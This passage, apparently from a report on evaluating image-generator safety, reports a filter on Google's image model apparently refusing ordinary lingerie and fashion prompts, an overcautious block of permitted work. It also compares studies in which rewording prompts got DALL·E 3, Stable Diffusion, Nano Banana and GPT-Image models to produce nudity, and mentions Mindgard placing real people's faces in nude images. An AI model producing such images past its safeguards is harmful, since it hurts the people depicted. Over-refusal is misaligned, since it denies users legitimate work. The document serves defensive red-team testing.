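| | Kharlapenko and colleagues | Mustafa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Headline rate | 13.3% on nudity | 74.47% |
| Generator | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 |
| Prompts | About 500, from an automated search | Number not stated, designed by hand |
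| Pictures per prompt | 3 | 4 |
| Judge | Gemini, then people | Q16, an automatic classifier |
| Counted as forbidden | Explicit nudity only | Unsafe content, including nudity and violence |

(The text of the April study names version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, while its results table names 1.5.)

The 74.47% success rate is partly due to generating four pictures per prompt. With one picture per prompt, the same kind of request succeeded 54.95% of the time. If pictures from the same prompt were independent, four tries would have raised this to about 96%. The lower actual rate suggests that some prompts nearly always worked and others hardly ever did. If White Circle's prompts behaved the same way, the 4.5% per-picture estimate is too low.

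The automatic judge, Q16, is another weak point. White Circle also tested it, and its precision on nudity was 0.22 for Nano Banana 2 pictures, 0.27 for DALL·E 3, 0.58 for Leonardo.ai and 0.80 for GPT-Image-2. Its precision on the April study's pictures could be higher or lower than any of these. The other two automatic judges in that study gave rates of 73.55% and 66.89% for the same kind of request, which are not far from Q16's, but Mustafa and colleagues didn't check any of the three against human labels.

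They also tested four commercial systems, Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, with 150 attempts for each kind of request. Success rates ranged from 49.33% to 74.00%. The gap between these figures and White Circle's 13.3% is too large to be due to chance. With 150 attempts, the interval around 74% runs from about 66% to 80%.

A broader definition of forbidden content probably accounts for some of it. White Circle's own rates also rose well above 13% on some other subjects. But the April study, which reports using existing safety checkers and "qualitative inspection" to decide what counted, doesn't specify which it applied to the commercial systems' pictures. Four of the 20 rates, including 62.33%, also don't match any whole number of successes in 150 attempts.

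The April study is good evidence that simple rewording often works on an old open model with weak protection. Its commercial results give operators a reason to include handwritten rewordings in their tests, but they're too poorly documented to use as an estimate of how often current services fail.

### The October 2026 retests

White Circle also tested the image models that OpenAI and Google released after its original tests. EURweb reports the results in *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, which draws on the news site Startup Fortune.

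| Company | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 2: 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1: 20.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2: 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare: 7.8% |

As before, a prompt counted as successful if at least one of three pictures broke the nudity rules. Both rates more than doubled. If each test used about 500 prompts, chance alone would rarely produce differences this large, but EURweb doesn't give the number of prompts.

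It's also unclear whether people verified the new results. The 9.5% and 3.3% are White Circle's human-verified figures, while EURweb says only that the researchers used criteria calibrated against human reviewers. If the new figures are Gemini's verdicts alone, the earlier rates to compare them with are 15.8% and 5.1%. The newer models would still look worse in that comparison, but by much less.

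According to Watson, White Circle suggested two explanations. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or the companies may have put more effort into new abilities than into safeguards. There is no evidence yet for either explanation. EURweb adds that changes to the image models or their moderation could be responsible. OpenAI and Google hadn't answered questions about the findings from the technology site Ars Technica when Watson published its report. On 14 October, Infobae still reported no reply from OpenAI.

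An operator that builds on another company's image model shouldn't assume that a newer version is safer. The old test results no longer apply once the model changes.

### Testing again after every change

The operator should repeat the test after any change to the word list, the prompt classifier, the image model, the output check, or the instructions for any language model that handles prompts before the image model. If another company runs the image model, that company may change it without notice, so the operator should also test on a regular schedule.

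Each retest needs both old and new prompts. Rerunning the old prompts shows whether a fix has undone an earlier one, and because the prompts are the same, it reveals even fairly small changes. New prompts are needed because developers may have fixed the old ones without solving the underlying problem. *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, gives an example. The security company Mindgard had found a way to make ChatGPT put real people's faces into nude pictures. OpenAI said it had fixed this, but Mindgard then showed the BBC a new picture it had made with a different approach. A retest with only the original prompts might have recorded the fix as a complete success.

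The innocent prompts belong in every retest too. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone who works in the lingerie and sleepwear industry describes months of successful product pictures followed by several days of constant refusals, including for text prompts with ordinary fashion terms such as "bikini". This one customer's account doesn't establish what changed. But if a filter update caused the refusals, a test with only forbidden requests would not have revealed the problem, and could even have made the update look like an improvement.
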